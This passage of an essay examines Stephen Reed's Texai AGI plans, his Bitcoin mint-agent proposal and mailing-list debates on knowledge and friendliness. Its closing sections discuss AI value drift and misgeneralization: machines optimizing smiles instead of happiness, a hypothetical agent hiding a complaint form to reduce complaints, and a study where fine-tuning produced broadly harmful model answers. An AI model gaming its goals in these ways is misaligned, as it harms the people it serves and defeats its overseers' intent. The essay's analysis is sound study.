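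Reed wanted a single program, the mint agent, to create every block on a fixed ten-minute schedule. With no competition, there would be no need for an expensive puzzle. Other computers would check the mint's work. If Alice pays Bob, the process is as follows:

1. Alice's computer records the payment in a log. It sends the payment to the mint with a hash of the log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the log.
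2. The mint records the arrival and returns a hash of its own log. Each side now has evidence of what the other recorded and in what order.
3. The mint checks the payment. If it is valid and the mint accepts it, the mint broadcasts it to the network, including to Bob.
4. Every ten minutes the mint builds a block. The other computers build the same block from the same payments and compare the results.

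If the results differ, an audit agent investigates and can ban a misbehaving computer. A recovery agent can cancel the last block and have a backup mint replace it. The computers settle remaining disputes by voting, with each vote weighted by the bitcoins its owner has staked. Reed expected Alice to get an acknowledgment in less than a second, although her payment would usually wait up to ten minutes to enter a block.

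A mint on one fixed machine would be an obvious target, so Reed made the agent "nomadic". Every computer runs the same software. When a host finishes its turn, it signs a record of the agent's current state and sends it to the next host. A configuration agent selects the hosts, perhaps 100 fast and reliable computers called "super peers". Reed claimed that the system would keep working as long as fewer than half of its replicas were faulty, compared with fewer than a third for earlier methods without tamper-evident logs.

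The design is weaker against collusion than this figure might suggest. Reed expected a few branded companies to control most of the super peers. If one group controlled 60 of the 100, a random draw would give that group the configuration agent 60 percent of the time. The other computers would still catch a forged payment when they rebuilt the block. Proving that the mint had ignored a payment would be harder, because Alice would have no receipt.

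In the announcement, Reed called the idea "half-baked so to speak" because he had not yet written the code. He planned to switch Bitcoin to the new system in early 2016, after a year of public testing and only with wide approval. Replying on the Bitcoin developers' list, a member posting as Odinn Cyberguerrilla agreed that Bitcoin was losing the computers that store its full record, but thought that banning "misbehaving" ones sounded more like morality than mathematics, and suggested paying people to run such computers instead. Benjamin Cordes thought the paper was "not bad" but was certain that Bitcoin would never change so drastically, and told Reed to launch his own currency. Bitcoin did not adopt the proposal.

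Reed mentions neither Texai nor Albus in the paper, but his design resembles the Texai plan. He describes a hierarchical network of agents with different roles, separates the agents from the machines that host them, and replicates their data. However, these agents all run one fixed program and don't learn, and the layers of their hierarchy route messages through hubs instead of planning over longer and longer periods as in Texai. Texai's agents also needed people to teach them, whereas Reed wanted mostly "no humans in the loop" for Bitcoin, apart from the owners of the computers. The proposal is better evidence of his continuing interest in organizing agents than of progress on Texai.

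### AI-BlockChain

The company AI-BlockChain has a clearer link to Texai. The profile aggregator Nyne lists Reed as the company's chief scientist, with Texai and Cycorp among his earlier employers. According to The Org, he co-founded AI-BlockChain in 2014 to build the components needed to bootstrap AGI.

The job site Employbl names Reed on its page for the company, where the company describes itself in the first person. The description covers a payment platform in which "AI agents, known as Super Peers" maintain the ledger, and a commonsense knowledge base that extends OpenCyc, WordNet and Wiktionary. It fits the profiles well, since Reed had used the term "Super Peers" in his Bitcoin paper and all three sources in Texai. The company's stated mission is "to create artificial general intelligence by conversation".

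The description also mentions a dialog system for acquiring skills, and an expert system available on the web, on Amazon Alexa devices and in mobile apps. If this is accurate, Reed's work on conversation was used in a product. But the description is promotional and includes no example of a skill the system learned from a user. It also doesn't make clear whether the Super Peers can learn or only carry out fixed roles, like the agents in the Bitcoin paper.

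## Reed's mailing-list arguments on knowledge, learning and friendliness

Reed planned to reach AGI through conversation, but his plan still started from a stock of hand-made knowledge. Jim Lewis, who had already called the roadmap overly ambitious, objected to that starting point in December 2007. He admitted that he didn't know much about Cyc, but said its basic premise went against everything he believed about AGI, which he thought was about "programming programming". He believed developers should write software that acquires knowledge, and he saw building a large knowledge base by hand as the opposite.

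Reed agreed that the general public should teach the system, but he thought Texai needed some hand-written knowledge of events to understand its first sentences. To store the meaning of "Mary sold Tom the book", for example, a program needs a representation of a sale, with a seller, a buyer and goods.

So they disagreed mainly about how much a system must know before it can learn the rest. Reed called it a "disputed hypothesis" that symbolic logic and Good Old-Fashioned AI, the tradition of programming with explicit symbols and rules, would work. He also told Lewis that he generally prioritized reading about other approaches over coding, because a developer can easily go too far with one approach before finding that someone else has published a better one.

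### The case for starting with knowledge

Lenat had tried something close to Lewis's approach before he began Cyc. His 1976 program AM, the Automated Mathematician, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding new ones. One rule was to generalize any concept with very few examples. AM rediscovered the natural numbers and the primes, and then stopped finding interesting concepts.

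In Lenat's explanation, each interesting discovery drew on about 24 rules, and each rule contributed to about 24 discoveries. With R rules and D discoveries, the number of links between rules and discoveries is about 24R and also about 24D, so D ≈ R. A program that can't invent new rules will therefore stop after about as many discoveries as it has rules. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could invent rules but ran into similar limits. He concluded that a learning program first needs a large stock of ordinary knowledge.

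That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The numbers come from one program in one subject, and Lenat never published its code. Ritchie and Hanna argued in 1984 that he had documented AM badly, which left it unclear how much of its success came from the rules. Lenat later attributed some of the success to Lisp, the programming language he used. A small change to a mathematical function written in Lisp often produces another meaningful function, but a small change to a rule of thumb usually produces nonsense.

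Cycorp nevertheless built on Lenat's conclusion. In *Searching for Common Sense*, Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues write that Cyc was founded on the idea that effective machine learning depends on a core of knowledge that gives new information a context. After twenty years of work, they thought Cyc had enough of this core to begin adding to its own knowledge, and they tried to have it do so from the web.

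Lenat had people enter the core by hand because he believed books leave it out. In Lenat's (1995) example, half of a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half of a table isn't a table. He thought even children's encyclopedias were unlikely to mention such facts. If he was right, a program that learned only from text would miss much of common sense.

### What Reed saw at Cycorp

Some of Reed's recollections support Lewis. In September 2008 a member of the AGI list asked why Cycorp didn't build its knowledge base from English sentences, given that the company claimed Cyc could translate them into logic. Reed answered that a well-prepared ontologist could add a concept very quickly by pointing and clicking, while Cyc's English tools were incomplete and performed relatively poorly. He recalled that some sentences of over 15 words took very long to parse.

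According to Reed, Cycorp always had at least three computational linguists with doctorates working on English during his time there. But they had to maintain many old parsers, and the code for understanding English was separate from the code for producing it. Reed treated this as a design problem that Texai's two-way grammar could avoid. Cycorp's experience may also be evidence against the idea that a large core of common sense makes language much easier to learn. Cyc was, in Reed's words to Lewis, the world's largest knowledge base, so it should have been the first system to benefit, but after two decades its staff still found manual entry faster.

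The questioner also thought Cyc's main limitation was that people had to describe English to it formally. Reed agreed, although he was still writing Texai's grammar rules by hand.

Reasoning with a large knowledge base is also slow. In February 2008 the AI researcher Pei Wang wrote on the list that resolution, a standard method of automated proof, is intractable on a huge knowledge base. Reed agreed and described how Cycorp's programmers had spent many years working around the problem. They made Cyc skip rules that didn't matter in the current context, replaced common chains of inference with ordinary code, and had Cyc return easy answers while it searched for harder ones. They also used machine learning to estimate which rules were worth trying.

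Reed had proposed another remedy in his last talk at Cycorp, in the summer of 2006. For an application that often looks up which company supplies a given part, a programmer would give the system sample questions of that form. The system would find the proofs once and turn them into executable code, so it could answer later questions of the same form without searching for rules. Reed thought this could make some queries ten thousand times faster, cutting ten seconds to a millisecond. He expected to use the technique in Texai, but it only helps with kinds of question that someone has anticipated, and a general intelligence would face many unanticipated ones.

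In an obituary of Cyc, Liu estimates that the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Liu also found that all its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that companies like Oracle and IBM also offered. This is fairly strong evidence against Cyc as a route to AGI. It's weaker evidence against the premise that knowledge must come first, because a defender can always reply that the core was still too small. But that reply also makes the premise hard to test.

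### Learning from text

Lenat acknowledged in the 1990s that nobody knew how far users could get with something simpler that lacked common sense, and he expected experience to answer the question. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* quotes his remark some 30 years later and says the question still hasn't been conclusively answered. The paper also reports significant progress on many of the tasks Lenat had in mind for Cyc, including retrieving information and semi-automatically linking outside data sources.

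Large language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text, can now answer Lenat's question about peanut butter and tables without an ontologist having entered the answer. Lenat was probably right that writers rarely state such facts, but writers constantly rely on them, for example when one character gives another half of a lump of dough or throws away a broken table. With enough text, a program can learn these facts even if no sentence states them.

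These systems also use formal logic, but often after the model has done most of its learning, whereas Reed wanted the logic in place before most of the learning began. For instance, a language model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a separate program can then check every step for mistakes.

So Lewis was closer to the truth about where a system's knowledge would come from. Reed's expectation that ordinary people would instruct AI systems in plain English has held up much better than his method for making that possible.

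Language models also give Reed some support in another dispute. In April 2008, Mike Tintner sent him work by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who argues that people's knowledge of dogs, for example, is partly made up of how dogs look and sound and how people handle them. Reed replied that Texai's knowledge would have to stay "crisp and symbolic" until the dialog system worked, and that images could come later, when Texai could see a dog. Models trained only on text have since become very good at conversation without being able to see.

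In early 2008, a reader of Reed's blog described a test for an automatic programmer, which was to write a simple Java server that sends back whatever it receives. Reed listed what a system would need to know, from network connections to the meaning of "echo". He expected much of the effort to go into learning this background from human teachers, and he thought the system would first write the program during a conversation with one of them. Another list member doubted that such a system could cope with real programming, which often requires finding the right textbook for an unfamiliar task or noticing that a software change has made the textbook out of date.

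### What Reed wrote about friendliness

Reed's list for the server task also included "programming safety", which he explained as "be Friendly and do not cause the host to crash". The capital F suggests that he had Yudkowsky's term in mind. He knew some of Yudkowsky's work, having written on SL4 in 2002 that Yudkowsky described the shortcomings of semantic nets (networks of linked concepts) well. But the list's only example of a safety problem is an ordinary software fault, and Reed treated friendliness as one more piece of programming knowledge, alongside test cases and error handling.

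Reed didn't develop this into a theory of Friendly AI in the roadmap thread or the 2009 paper. In the paper, he cited Texai's ability to influence its mentors' beliefs through what it told them as evidence that it would have a grounded notion of its mentors. He didn't discuss when such influence would be acceptable. His 2012 biography on Sched lists thirteen interests, including the Singularity, nanotechnology and life extension, but not AI safety. A short biography is weak evidence of what he thought about, but this one fits the rest of what he wrote.

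The omission matters because Reed wanted Texai to change itself. He had already outlined steps toward a seed AI for Cyc, and he described the Texai roadmap as leading to the Singularity, when AI would surpass human intelligence and transform the world. In April 2007 he preferred that self-modifying systems write source code and then compile it, and he had experimented with replacing parts of a Java program while it ran. A mentor who could program might review a change in source code before allowing it, but would find it far harder to review a change in machine code, which Reed later wanted Texai to write.

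Yudkowsky thought an AI's values were most at risk when it modified itself. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he analyzed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's, and how far its designers could determine the differences. Such differences are a problem for Turing's idea of educating a machine like a child, which Reed had adopted, because a child already has human emotions when its lessons begin, while a program has nothing equivalent unless someone builds it in.

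In his later essay *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected, by default, that researchers with shallow insight would build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes would make it more capable overall, but some of them may also shift its values. Eventually it would become intelligent enough to improve itself without further drift, and its values would then stay fixed, whatever they were. Yudkowsky wanted the builders to understand the system deeply from the start, a demanding standard that Reed's design gave no way of meeting.

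Ben Goertzel's approach was closer to Reed's. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, he looked for ways to make a good outcome more likely, though not guaranteed. He proposed ethical instruction suited to the AI's stage of development, a stable hierarchy of goals, and relatively slow early rounds of self-improvement with plenty of human involvement. In Reed's design, mentors could have taught ethics, and the value-judgment modules in Albus's nodes could have scored plans for harm as well as cost. But Reed didn't assign them these jobs, and a hierarchy of controllers can be just as efficient when its goals are bad.

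### Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard

A system could still learn the wrong thing from ethical lessons. Yudkowsky debated this in June 2006 with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, on SL4 and several other lists. Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then rewarding more powerful machines when people were happy.

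Yudkowsky objected that a machine could pass every test in training and still have learned a different value from the one intended. If every happy person in the training examples is also smiling, "make people happy" and "produce smiling faces" lead to the same rewards, so training doesn't determine which one the machine learns. The difference appears only when the machine becomes powerful enough to produce smiles without making people happy. Yudkowsky's extreme example was a machine that fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

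Hibbard thought that a machine capable of this would recognize human happiness too well to be fooled by smiley faces. Yudkowsky answered that the problem affected supervised learning (learning from labeled examples) and reinforcement in general, and that Hibbard could always appeal to some unspecified "different algorithm" that didn't have it. On 7 June Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky hadn't demonstrated a general problem and was relying on specific examples, such as primitive neural networks. They had not resolved this by 15 June, when Hibbard quoted the exchange again.

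Hibbard was right that the failure of a crude system doesn't prove that every system will fail. But better recognition solves only part of the problem, because a machine might distinguish smiley faces from happy people and still aim for smiley faces, if that is the value its training produced.

Yudkowsky was objecting to Hibbard's proposal, which lacked a defense that Reed's system would have had. In Reed's sample lesson, Texai asks its mentor before it extends a rule. If a mentor at a sports club taught an agent to keep the members happy, the agent could ask whether anything that makes them smile would count, and the mentor could say no. Texai would also store its rules as explicit statements. As long as those statements controlled its behavior, the mentor would be correcting the rule the agent actually used. This is much harder with a neural network.

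The agent would still have to think to ask the question, and in the sample lesson Texai misunderstood "on fire" without noticing. The mentor would also have to foresee how the agent might act on an answer. If the agent asks whether fewer complaints mean happier members, the mentor might say yes, thinking of better coaching and cleaner changing rooms, and the agent might then make the complaint form harder to find. It would have learned the wrong value even though it checked its generalization and the mentor approved it.

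Narrower questions would be safer, but there would be too many of them. If 20 yes-or-no features of a situation can affect what the agent should do, there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible combinations. A mentor who answered a thousand questions, each about one combination, would cover less than 0.1 percent of them. Reed faced the same trade-off in teaching language. For a story in which a reflection "stared", he suggested that a mentor could teach Texai a separate rule for that figure of speech, and he acknowledged that this was more direct but less general.

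Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, also argued that the teachers of young AIs should be well-adjusted people, subject to public monitoring and the kind of screening used for people who control major weapons. Reed hoped for a multitude of volunteers and didn't mention screening them. Screening might have kept out malicious mentors, but it wouldn't have helped the well-meaning mentor at the sports club.

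More recent evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to primitive networks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The trained model then gave harmful or anti-human answers to about 20 percent of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. The context of the examples changed what the model learned, which gives some reason to think that a mentor's explanations could help, even if they can't cover every case.
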